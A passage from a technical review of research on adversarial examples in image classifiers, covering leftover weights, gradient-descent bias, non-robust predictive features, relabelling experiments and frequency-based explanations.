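Scores and slopes alone can't distinguish these cases, but other tests can. One is to train a new classifier on the perturbed inputs, as the relabelled-data experiments do, since only the faint inputs carry information it can learn from. Another is to check whether a perturbation made for one classifier also works against a second. Classifiers trained on separate samples of the faint inputs will weight them in the same direction, so a perturbation against one works against the other, as Tsipras and colleagues note. Leftover random weights from two independent starts have unrelated signs, so a perturbation made for one classifier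 acts as noise on the other. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti argue that attacks on leftover weights should carry over to other models because the weights are random, but this seems mistaken unless the models share the same starting weights. Many directions will have large weights in both models, but the attack also has to match the signs of those weights.

Leftover weights are also easy to remove. A linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero never has any. Neural networks generally need a random start, because neurons that begin identical receive identical updates, but a penalty on large weights can remove nearly all of the leftover weight. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, each training step multiplies an unused weight by 0.99995, and after 100,000 steps less than 1% of it is left. The penalty has much less effect on a weight that helps predict the label,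 because training on the data keeps restoring it.

### Neural networks trained on a flat slice of the input space

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that leftover weights make some neural networks vulnerable. They assume that:

- the network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons;
- gradient descent trains only that layer, from the standard random start, with the output weights fixed at ±1/√m;
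- the training data lie *exactly* in a linear subspace (a flat slice through the origin) of the d-dimensional input space, which leaves ℓ directions in which no image ever varies.

Each training step adds a mixture of training images to a neuron's weights. These images have no component in the ℓ unused directions, so the corresponding part of the weights stays at its random starting value. At any point in the subspace where k of the m neurons are active, the slope of the score in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

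√( kℓ / 2md ).

If half the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are unused, the slope comes to 0.47 per unit of Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10-sized input whose values have a typical size of 1 has a length of about 55. If its score were 5 and the slope stayed the same, an attacker could flip the label with a change of length 11 or less.

But a ReLU network's slope can change as the input changes. A further theorem proves that a perturbation still flips the label, under the stronger assumption that ℓ is at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). At CIFAR-10 size with 90% of directions unused, this allows at most eight hidden neurons. The bound on the perturbation's size is also large in that case. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have the helpful sign, the bound is about 48 times the score, or 240 for the input of length 55. The theorem therefore helps explain what happens as the dimension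 grows, but is of little use for networks of any practical size. Melamed and colleagues regard the restriction on width as a limitation of their proof technique.

For every image, the perturbation in this theorem points in the same direction or its exact opposite, and that direction depends only on the network's random starting weights. It should therefore work on many images, but not on a network whose starting weights were drawn independently.

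Melamed and colleagues proved that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce the slope in the unused directions, as they do in the toy model. They then tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits flattened onto 32 directions. As the first layer's starting weights shrank, both unrestricted attacks and attacks in the unused directions needed larger perturbations. Attacks confined to the 32 directions in use stayed about as easy as before. So leftover weights can cause vulnerability when the data are exactly flat, but removing them doesn't remove every adversarial example.

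### What gradient descent prefers

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which the starting weights don't matter. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all the points in a cluster share one label. Each cluster's centre lies at distance √d from the origin, and its points scatter around the centre with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each direction. The centres must be nearly perpendicular to one another, and there can't be too many of them. The network again has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, but training now adjusts both layers. Training uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and continues indefinitely after the network has fitted all the training data.

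Under these assumptions a robust network exists. It has one neuron per cluster, with a threshold that keeps the neuron inactive unless the input is close to that cluster. To fool this network, an attacker has to move a typical point by more than √d/8. Frei and colleagues proved that, if both labels have a fair share of the clusters, gradient flow instead converges to a network that labels new data accurately but can be fooled by a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k). As the number of clusters k grows, this length shrinks relative to √d. The result generalises an earlier one by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, which required the training points themselves to be nearly perpendicular.

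Suppose d = 10,000 and the data form 100 exactly perpendicular clusters with almost no scatter, half with each label, and each centred 100 from the origin. An attacker starting from a centre has to move at least 50 to bring the robust network's score to zero, but only 10 to do the same to a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from all 100 clusters. The move of 10 changes the input by 1 along each of the 100 cluster directions, a hundredth of each centre's distance from the origin, and the small effects on the score add up. The proof shows that the trained ReLU networks, although they aren't linear, are sensitive to all the clusters at once in much the same way.

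Gradient flow ends up there because it favours networks that fit the data with small parameters. More exactly, it converges to a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared parameters while giving every training point a score of at least 1 for its label. In the example, a network can use the same two neurons for all the clusters, one for each label. The robust network that Frei and colleagues construct needs 100 neurons with large thresholds, and its sum of squared parameters is about 700 times as large. Both networks label natural data correctly, so nothing in ordinary training favours the robust one.

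This perturbation follows the sum of the cluster centres, each with the sign of its label. The direction of that sum separates the two classes almost perfectly, so it is a predictive pattern, much like the average of the faint inputs. It is also the same for every network that gradient flow can reach on this data, so the perturbation transfers. But unlike the attack on the faint inputs, it moves the point outside the data. In the example, the theorem requires a scatter of at most about 0.0024, so a shift of 10 is more than 4,000 standard deviations. The attacked point combines a large component of one cluster with small components of all the others, which no natural point does. A perturbation can therefore consist of patterns that predict the label and still produce an input far from anything in the training data.

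The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. A linear classifier can separate the data, which isn't true of most photographs. At CIFAR-10 size, with perpendicular cluster centres and a scatter of 1/√d, the theorem allows only nine clusters, though Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more. With nine clusters, √(d/k) is a third of √d, before including the unknown constant.

### Which case trained image networks resemble

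Neither theorem covers a deep convolutional network trained on photographs, so we have to rely on indirect evidence. Most of that evidence suggests that leftover weights aren't the main cause. Adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks, and leftover weights can't explain this because each network's initial weights are set independently. Practitioners also commonly train image networks with a penalty on large weights, which should shrink any unused ones, but the networks remain easy to fool.

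Adding noise to training images varies inputs that would otherwise stay constant, so training starts to shrink the leftover weights attached to them. Noise helped greatly against adversarial examples on the synthetic line drawings of Kindermans and Staats, where many directions probably never varied, but it barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST. The attacks on MNIST were much larger, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that leftover weights matter more for clean synthetic data than for scanned or photographed images.

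To support their assumption, Melamed and colleagues report that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance in the images, and conclude that the data lie close to a much smaller subspace. The other 2,856 directions still share the remaining 5%, which gives them a standard deviation about a sixteenth of that in the leading 216. Training can adjust the weights in those directions, though slowly. Their scale is close to that of the faint feature in the first example, which varied a twentieth as much as the visible one and was just as informative.

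A large weight on a direction in which the data vary little does not show whether the classifier has learned a predictive pattern. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti cite a finding that linear classifiers can put high weight on the directions in which the data vary least, and they take it as a sign that the data failed to constrain the weights. But a faint pattern that predicts the label would also produce large weights on those directions.

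## Predictive patterns that people do not use

In a toy dataset, faint predictive patterns exist because someone put them there. Whether photographs contain them is a matter for experiment, and three claims about them need separate evidence:

- Ordinary image data contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.
- Networks trained in the ordinary way rely on these patterns.
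- The patterns account for all adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that the patterns exist and that networks rely on them. The title of their paper suggests that the patterns also account for all adversarial examples, but they disclaimed this in a footnote and again in their replies to critics (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019, *Discussion and Author Responses*).

### The definitions

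A feature, for Ilyas and colleagues, is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful (for some ρ above zero) if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data distribution. It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

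E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. It points to the right class on natural images but, on average, to the wrong class under attack.

For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the second average exactly. Under a max-norm limit it is

usefulness − ε × S / s,

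where S is the sum of the feature's absolute weights and s is its standard deviation before scaling. The term ε × S is the same one that appears in the linearity argument. Take the visible and faint features from the earlier two-feature example, where the faint one varies a twentieth as much. If the attacker can change each input by 0.1, the definitions give the values below.

| | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
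|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Faint feature | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Visible feature plus 50 times an irrelevant input | 0.67 | −2.73 |

The last row shows a flaw that Goh found in the definition. The irrelevant input has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no connection with the label. Mixing it into the visible feature produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the part people can see. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust function that agrees with it on all natural data, so every dataset has "non-robust features" under this definition.

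Goh also looked for a more natural example in CIFAR-10's images of trucks and frogs. None of the principal directions of these images was clearly both useful and non-robust. He built such a feature by adding up many directions that were each weak and non-robust, much as Tsipras and colleagues' classifier averages thousands of weakly predictive inputs.

Because the definition lets in so much, the case for interesting non-robust features rests mainly on experiments.

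### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that predicts the label on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
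3. Perturb the image, within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class. Spread evenly, this is a change of about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set in the random version looks randomly labelled. In the next-class version, every label looks wrong.

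| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine, such as "dog" and "insect". Its figures are hard to compare with guessing, because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs.)

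The new network classified unperturbed CIFAR-10 test photographs much more accurately than the 10% expected from guessing. Whatever it learned from perturbations towards "frog" must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures of frogs.

This is hard to explain if perturbations are meaningless noise that fools one particular network. If an attack worked only through leftover weights on inputs that never vary, a new network could learn to associate those inputs with the target labels, but this would not help it classify the test photographs. Engstrom and colleagues make the same argument about any feature that a network weights heavily but that doesn't generalise.

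The next-class version is the harder test, because the visible content of the training images consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that learned what dogs look like from this training set would call them frogs. Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and the next class to 16.2%. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label to only 5.8% and the next class to 65.5%. These perturbations apparently contain much less of the faint evidence, so the new network learned mostly from the visible content.

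The result refutes the claim that adversarial perturbations are meaningless, but the perturbed images could still be off-distribution. A perturbation can consist of real patterns and still produce an image unlike any natural one, as in Frei and colleagues' clusters. The result is also compatible with the low likelihoods that Song and colleagues measured. It does undermine the idea that the network fails only because it has no relevant experience of such inputs.

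#### Could visible features have leaked in?

An attack towards "cat" may make an image slightly more cat-like in ways that people could see if the change were larger. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker who can move the feature by only 0.1 can't change its sign. But if the target labels are random, the feature's original values are unrelated to those labels, and the shift of 0.1 is a weak but consistent clue to them. A new network trained on the attacked images and their target labels could learn the visible feature from that clue, then use it to classify the test images, where it has its full value of +1 or −1.

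Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the accuracy this could explain. He took the ten features of a robust linear model, because he could verify their robustness exactly. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only those features. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% in the random version and 6.81% in the next-class version.

The leakage in the random version is substantial. Goh's ten features explain about a quarter of the new network's accuracy above the 10% expected by guessing. This calculation compares his 23.5% with the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. Goh uses 88% as the total, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. As he points out, his estimate of leakage is a lower bound, since non-linear robust features might leak more. In the next-class version, the ten features did worse than guessing,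 so leakage can't explain the new network's 43.7% accuracy.

Goh's contaminated features don't account for the result either, for a reason other than leakage. An attack on such a feature mostly changes the irrelevant input, not the visible part. In the next-class version, the new network would then associate the visible part with the wrong class and fail on the test set. The next-class result is therefore evidence of patterns that are both predictive and easy to reverse, which is more than the formal definition requires.

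#### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. He interpreted the relabelling experiment differently, arguing that it is one case of a more general effect in which a new model learns from an older model's errors.

Engstrom and colleagues accept most of this. A mediocre classifier might label a horse in a green field "frog" because many frogs appear against green backgrounds. A new network trained on that error learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true. A network can learn from an older model's errors only if that model made them by following patterns that hold in real data, so Wallace's result supports the claim that adversarial errors also follow such patterns. His experiment does show that learning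 from wrong labels isn't by itself evidence of imperceptible patterns. The claim that the patterns are imperceptible depends on the perturbations being small and on the next-class version ruling out leakage.

#### Replications

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets. Nakkiran repeated the next-class version with a smaller network and two larger perturbation limits. With a Euclidean limit of 2.5, the new network gave the correct label to 33.2% of test images and the next class to 27.3%. With a max-norm limit of 8/255, it gave the correct label to 23.7% and the next class to 40.4%.

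The accuracy was well above 10% each time, so the basic finding is solid. But Engstrom and colleagues also cite their results of 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks generalise better from the non-robust patterns than from the visible ones. Nakkiran's max-norm result suggests the opposite, so which patterns dominate probably depends on the attack and how the network is trained.

Medical images give similar results. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tested the random version on five datasets, with a max-norm limit of 4/255. The new networks beat chance on all five. Their accuracy, averaged across classes, was 59.24% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Mouton and colleagues didn't run the next-class version, so some of this success may come from leakage.

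### Removing the patterns from the training data

If ordinary networks are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust patterns, then training on data without those patterns should produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter the patterns out, since nobody has a list of them from which to remove them directly.

For each training image x, they recorded the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, g(x), which contain everything the network uses to choose a label. They then took an unrelated training image and changed it by gradient descent until its outputs were close to g(x), in symbols

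minimise over x′ the distance ‖ g(x′) − g(x) ‖.

The researchers gave the resulting image x's label. The image contains the features of x that the robust network uses. Its other features should be unrelated to the label, because they come from a randomly chosen starting image. As a control, the researchers made a second dataset the same way, using an ordinary network as the filter. They trained new networks on each dataset by ordinary training and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

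| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Euclidean limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, Euclidean limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The first three networks were trained on different data, and only the one trained on the robust dataset has much resistance to attack. This is evidence against the claim that ordinary training produces vulnerable networks whatever the data. It also supports the claim that networks rely on non-robust patterns, because removing those patterns changed how the networks behaved.

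However, training on the robust dataset gives only part of the benefit of adversarial training, and very little of it when larger perturbations are allowed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated the experiment and measured robust accuracy of 42.2% at a max-norm limit of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network reached 83.2% and 61.6% at the same limits.

There are two explanations for this shortfall. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, concluded that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability, and that the model or its training must contribute even when the features are robust. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who varied the linearity of MNIST networks.) *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* instead found signs that the network trained on the robust dataset had still learned non-robust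 features. It used that network to filter another dataset, and the resulting images looked like those that an ordinary network produces. A robust feature such as the shape of an ear may be made up of many fragile ones, which a network can learn through ordinary training on pictures of ears.

The second explanation fits the finding better, but it also weakens the original experiment. The accuracy figures still show that changing the data can make a network more robust. But if the robust dataset still contained usable non-robust patterns, the figures don't show how robust the network would be without them.

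#### How much networks rely on the patterns

The relabelling experiment shows that the original network is sensitive to these patterns, since its output changed when the attack added them. It doesn't show how much the network depends on them when classifying unaltered inputs.

A network trained on the control dataset labels 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly, even though the dataset's images mostly look like the unrelated pictures they started from. Leakage may have helped, as in the random version of the relabelling experiment, but the result suggests that non-robust patterns alone could be enough to classify many images correctly.

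Another indication is that networks lose accuracy when training discourages them from using the patterns. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%. Mouton and colleagues found losses of 2 to 12 percentage points on their medical datasets, including a drop from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue slides. The faint patterns therefore seem to add something to the visible ones, though much of the information they carry is redundant. Adversarial training also changes other properties of a network, so the missing patterns may not account for the whole loss.

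These patterns help only when the images are clean. On tissue slides altered by blur, noise, compression and similar corruptions, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.89%, compared with 45.78% for the adversarially trained network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can also mislead networks on photographs that have not been perturbed or corrupted.

### A mismatch between two ways of measuring distance

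Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model in which non-robust features have a precise geometric meaning. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, with mean +μ for one class and −μ for the other, and both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the points spread out in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ from the data and labels a new point x by the sign of

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ.

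Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to measuring every direction in units of its own standard deviation, which gives the Mahalanobis distance. The attacker's limit uses the Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike. The learner is vulnerable in directions where the data hardly vary, because a step that is short in Euclidean distance is long in the Mahalanobis distance the learner uses.

In the two-feature example, a change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for the visible feature and two standard deviations for the faint one. The Euclidean distance from either class mean to the decision boundary is 0.1, but it would be 1 if the classifier used the visible feature alone.

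Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version for an attacker who pays a penalty for longer perturbations, at a rate C. The attack raises the learner's loss by an amount proportional to

tr[ ( I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d,

where I is the identity matrix, d the number of dimensions and tr the sum of the diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. With C = 10 and a total variance of 2 over two directions, the formula gives 0.47 if the variances are 1 and 1, but 3.12 if they are 1.8 and 0.2.

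The loss in this theorem measures how improbable a point is under its own class, not the error rate. The attacker pushes the point away from its class mean, in whichever direction raises the loss most for a push of a given size. That direction may not lead towards the other class. The theorem therefore shows that mismatched distances make it easy to produce improbable points, but the classifier mislabels them only if the low-variance directions also help to separate the classes, as the faint feature does.

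A second theorem describes what adversarial training does in this model. It leaves the estimated means alone but replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ falls as the perturbation limit grows. The effect is to treat every direction as if it varied more than it does, and the relative increase is largest where the true variance is smallest. Setting λ = 4 for illustration raises the visible feature's variance from 1 to 1.46 and the faint feature's from 0.0025 to 0.276. The faint feature's weight drops from 20 times that of the visible one to about a quarter of it. The distance from a class mean to the boundary grows from 0.1 to 0.98, and accuracy on natural data falls from 92.1% to 84.4%.

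The faint feature is non-robust only because of how the perturbation limit measures distance. If the limit used the Mahalanobis distance, neither feature would be easier to attack than the other. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because people chose the measure of similarity that makes these changes count as small. The model's classifier is exactly linear, so the linearity argument and the pattern argument describe the same attack here. The model does not show whether low-variance directions in photographs predict the label. The evidence for that still comes from the relabelling experiment.

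### Do other training methods use the same patterns?

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should help a network however it learns. As well as ordinary supervised training, they tried three methods that learn from images without labels:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture;
- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture;
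- diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

They built a robust and a non-robust dataset with the same filtering procedure, using supervised networks as the filters. They trained a network on each dataset with each method, added a linear classifier, and tested the result on natural images. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves when trained on natural images.

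On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust dataset. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, and compared them with backdoors, which are meaningless patterns that someone plants in training data to trigger a chosen label.

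The findings are informative, but the conclusion depends on a stricter definition of "useful" than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who require only that a feature predict the label. A faint pattern can predict the label but help little in filling in a missing patch, because it accounts for so little of the picture. Contrastive learning may also discard it if cropping and recolouring disturb it. These methods would therefore probably overlook many faint patterns that are real. The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect, because a planted pattern doesn't occur in untouched test photographs, whereas the patterns in the relabelling experiment must.

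Some of the patterns carry over, because a score of 0.307 is higher than guessing would produce. A classifier that guesses on CIFAR-10 would score between 0.1 and 0.2, provided the method reaches at least 50% accuracy on natural images.

Li and colleagues also built non-robust datasets from networks trained without labels. Patterns from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy when a new network also learned by contrastive training, but 18.71% with supervised training and 10.09% with masked image modelling. Networks trained without labels therefore also have non-robust features, but largely different ones. The data contain many faint patterns, and the training method seems to determine which of them a network learns, so a full explanation of a network's weaknesses has to include both.

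Li and colleagues also call adversarial examples out-of-distribution, meaning not drawn from the natural data, and use this to explain why networks trained by different methods agree on ordinary images but have different weaknesses.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

That leaves the claim that non-robust patterns account for *all* adversarial examples, which is false. Nakkiran showed this in two ways.

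His simpler demonstration is a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are CIFAR-sized and either all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus slight random noise, and 10% of them have wrong labels. A classifier that checks whether the picture is dark or light could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, it failed on almost all test images after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels made it vulnerable, much as separating Tanay and Griffin's noise images made a linear classifier vulnerable.

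The more important demonstration concerns an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Nakkiran trained ten other networks of the same design from different random starts. He then searched for a perturbation x′ that would fool the first network f but none of the ten others f₁, …, f₁₀, by minimising

L(f, x′, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, true label).

Finally, he repeated the next-class relabelling experiment with these perturbations. All figures are for a max-norm limit of 8/255.

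| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the relabelled images: correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: next-class label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

So an attacker can find what Nakkiran calls bugs, perturbations that fool one network almost every time but rarely fool another and contain almost nothing that a new network can use.

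The 2.5% slightly overstates the perturbations' lack of useful evidence. Nakkiran's attack rewards perturbations that keep the ten other networks confident of the true label, so it may add faint evidence for the original class. In the next-class version, that evidence would help teach the new network the wrong answer. The random version avoids this problem because the original class is unrelated to the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a test of the random version with his attack, in which the new network's accuracy was 11.3%. This is very close to what guessing would give, which suggests that the perturbations lack useful evidence for the target class.

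Engstrom and colleagues replied that removing the bugs would not be enough, because the attacks that exploit real patterns would remain. They also saw the result as support for their account of transfer, since networks learned nothing from perturbations that don't transfer. In their own experiments with five network designs, the designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

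*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how common each kind of adversarial example is under standard attacks. For each successful attack on a network, it compares the average output of four other networks on the original image with their average output on the attacked one. These networks have the same design and training as the first but different random starts. The paper then divides the difference by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes involved. A score near 0 means that the attack barely changed the other networks' output, which suggests a bug. A score near 1 means that it changed their output about as much as a real change of class would, which suggests a shared predictive pattern.

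| Max-norm limit | Share of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a score below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Very small perturbations mostly exploit bugs, but at the usual limit of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks also affect the other networks. The proportions depend on the network. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful attacks still scored below 0.1 at 8/255, and that share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

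The bugs are also fragile. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images perturbed by Nakkiran's method, the attacked network returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. Images from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after the same changes.

The measure counts whatever transfers as a pattern in the data, but networks with the same design and training might share a weakness that has nothing to do with the data. Such a weakness is less likely to explain most cases, because perturbations also transfer between different designs, and because new networks learn from standard perturbations but not from ones that don't transfer. A score can also be high when only part of a perturbation is predictive. Nakkiran suggests that standard attacks usually combine a component that follows real patterns of the target class (a feature) with one that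 is specific to the network (a bug).

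## Whether the patterns are high-frequency, and whether people miss them

The relabelling experiments show that photographs contain predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, but they don't show what those patterns look like. A common suggestion is that they are high-frequency. On this view, networks pick up rapid variation between neighbouring pixels that people can't see, and attackers alter it. This fits the evidence from CIFAR-10 fairly well but the evidence from ImageNet poorly.

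### Splitting an image by frequency

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves that look like regular stripes. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image, and its amplitude is its strength. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and shade, while high-frequency waves add fine detail and sharp edges. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.52 and 0.48, their low-frequency part is the average, 0.50, and their high-frequency part is each pixel's difference from that average, +0.02 and −0.02.

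Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, compute the transform of a grey image X, with height H and width W, as

F(X)[k, l] = (1/√(HW)) × sum over all pixels (w, h) of X[w, h] · e^(−2πi(wk/W + hl/H)),

where k and l are the frequencies across and down the picture and i is the square root of −1. To get the low-frequency part, they set every entry farther than a radius r from zero frequency to zero, then reverse the transform. Subtracting the result from the original leaves the high-frequency part. Several other studies use the discrete cosine transform, which does the same job with ordinary cosine waves.

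Researchers have not agreed on a boundary between low and high frequencies. Published low-pass filters, which remove the high frequencies, keep anywhere from about 4% to more than three-quarters of the frequencies. The highest possible frequency also depends on the picture's width in pixels. A wave can repeat at most 16 times across a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture, but up to 112 times across a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, so the finest detail possible on CIFAR-10 is only a seventh of the way up the range on ImageNet.

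### Frequency, amplitude and visibility

Discussions of adversarial examples often run three properties together:

- A perturbation is high-frequency if it consists mostly of rapid waves, however strong they are.
- It is small in amplitude if it changes the pixel values only slightly, at whatever frequency.
- It is imperceptible if people don't notice it, which depends on its frequency and amplitude, and also on the viewer and the screen.

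A pattern's frequency doesn't determine whether people can see it. A checkerboard that alternates between black and white at every pixel has the highest possible frequency, but anyone looking closely can see it. Nobody would notice if every pixel got one step brighter, although that change has the lowest possible frequency. The pattern explanation requires only that people don't use the patterns, even if they can see them. People can see the grain of a wooden table, for example, and still ignore it when deciding that the object is a table.

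In photographs, high-frequency waves usually have small amplitudes. Jo and Bengio cite earlier findings that the power of a wave in natural images is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency, so its amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. A wave with ten times the frequency typically has about a tenth of the amplitude.

This gives a reason to expect weakness at high frequencies. As in the two-feature example, a fainter feature needs a larger weight to contribute as much to the score, so a pattern at ten times the frequency would need about ten times the weight. Yet the attacker's Euclidean limit allows the same change at every frequency. This reasoning depends on the faint high-frequency patterns predicting the label about as well as the low-frequency ones, and on training finding them. How well they predict the label probably varies between datasets.

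### Evidence that networks use high frequencies

Jo and Bengio made two altered copies of CIFAR-10 and of the SVHN house numbers. One copy of each kept only the low frequencies, about 37% of them all on CIFAR-10 and 6% on SVHN. The other deleted the same randomly chosen tenth of the frequencies from every image. The objects stayed recognisable, though the researchers judged this by eye and did not test it on viewers.

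They then trained deep networks on one version and tested them on all three. Accuracy differed by up to 28 percentage points between test sets, and networks trained on ordinary images had a gap of about 18 points on the low-frequency copy. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers barely narrowed the gaps, but training on all three versions together closed them.

The networks evidently depended on the mix of frequencies in their training images. That isn't quite the same as depending on high frequencies, because the random filter deletes low ones too. Filtering also leaves visible artefacts, which may cause errors in a network that wasn't trained on them.

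Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split eight CIFAR-10 test images into low- and high-frequency parts, using a radius of 12 as the cutoff, and tested a ResNet18 on the originals and both parts. The network correctly labeled each original image and its high-frequency part, which people can barely make out. It mislabeled the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to people. They picked these eight images to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is.

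A less selective experiment in the same paper gave a different impression. Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one part of each CIFAR-10 image, then tested them on whole images.

| Radius of the split | Share of frequencies in the low part | Test accuracy after training on the low part | Test accuracy after training on the high part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 19% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
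| 12 | 43% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 78% | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks trained on high frequencies fitted their training images well, but most did no better on the test images than the 10% expected from guessing. This result probably understates how useful high frequencies are for classifying images, because the test images also contained strong low-frequency waves that these networks had not been trained to handle.

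*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by filtering the training and test images in the same way. After severe filtering removed the low frequencies, ImageNet networks still reached 50% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The filtered images were nearly invisible until the researchers rescaled them to a standard contrast. So the patterns were hard to see because of their small amplitude, not because of their high frequency alone.

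Networks were still over 30% accurate on ImageNet pictures that the opposite filter had reduced to simple blobs of colour. They can apparently use patterns at both ends of the frequency range that people would struggle to use.

These results show that high frequencies contain useful information, but they don't measure how much an ordinary network needs it. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on images passed through a milder low-pass filter. On CIFAR-10, keeping about 22% of the frequencies lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4%. On ImageNet, keeping only 4% lowered it from 76.2% to 70.8%. High frequencies improve accuracy somewhat, but lower frequencies supply most of the same information.

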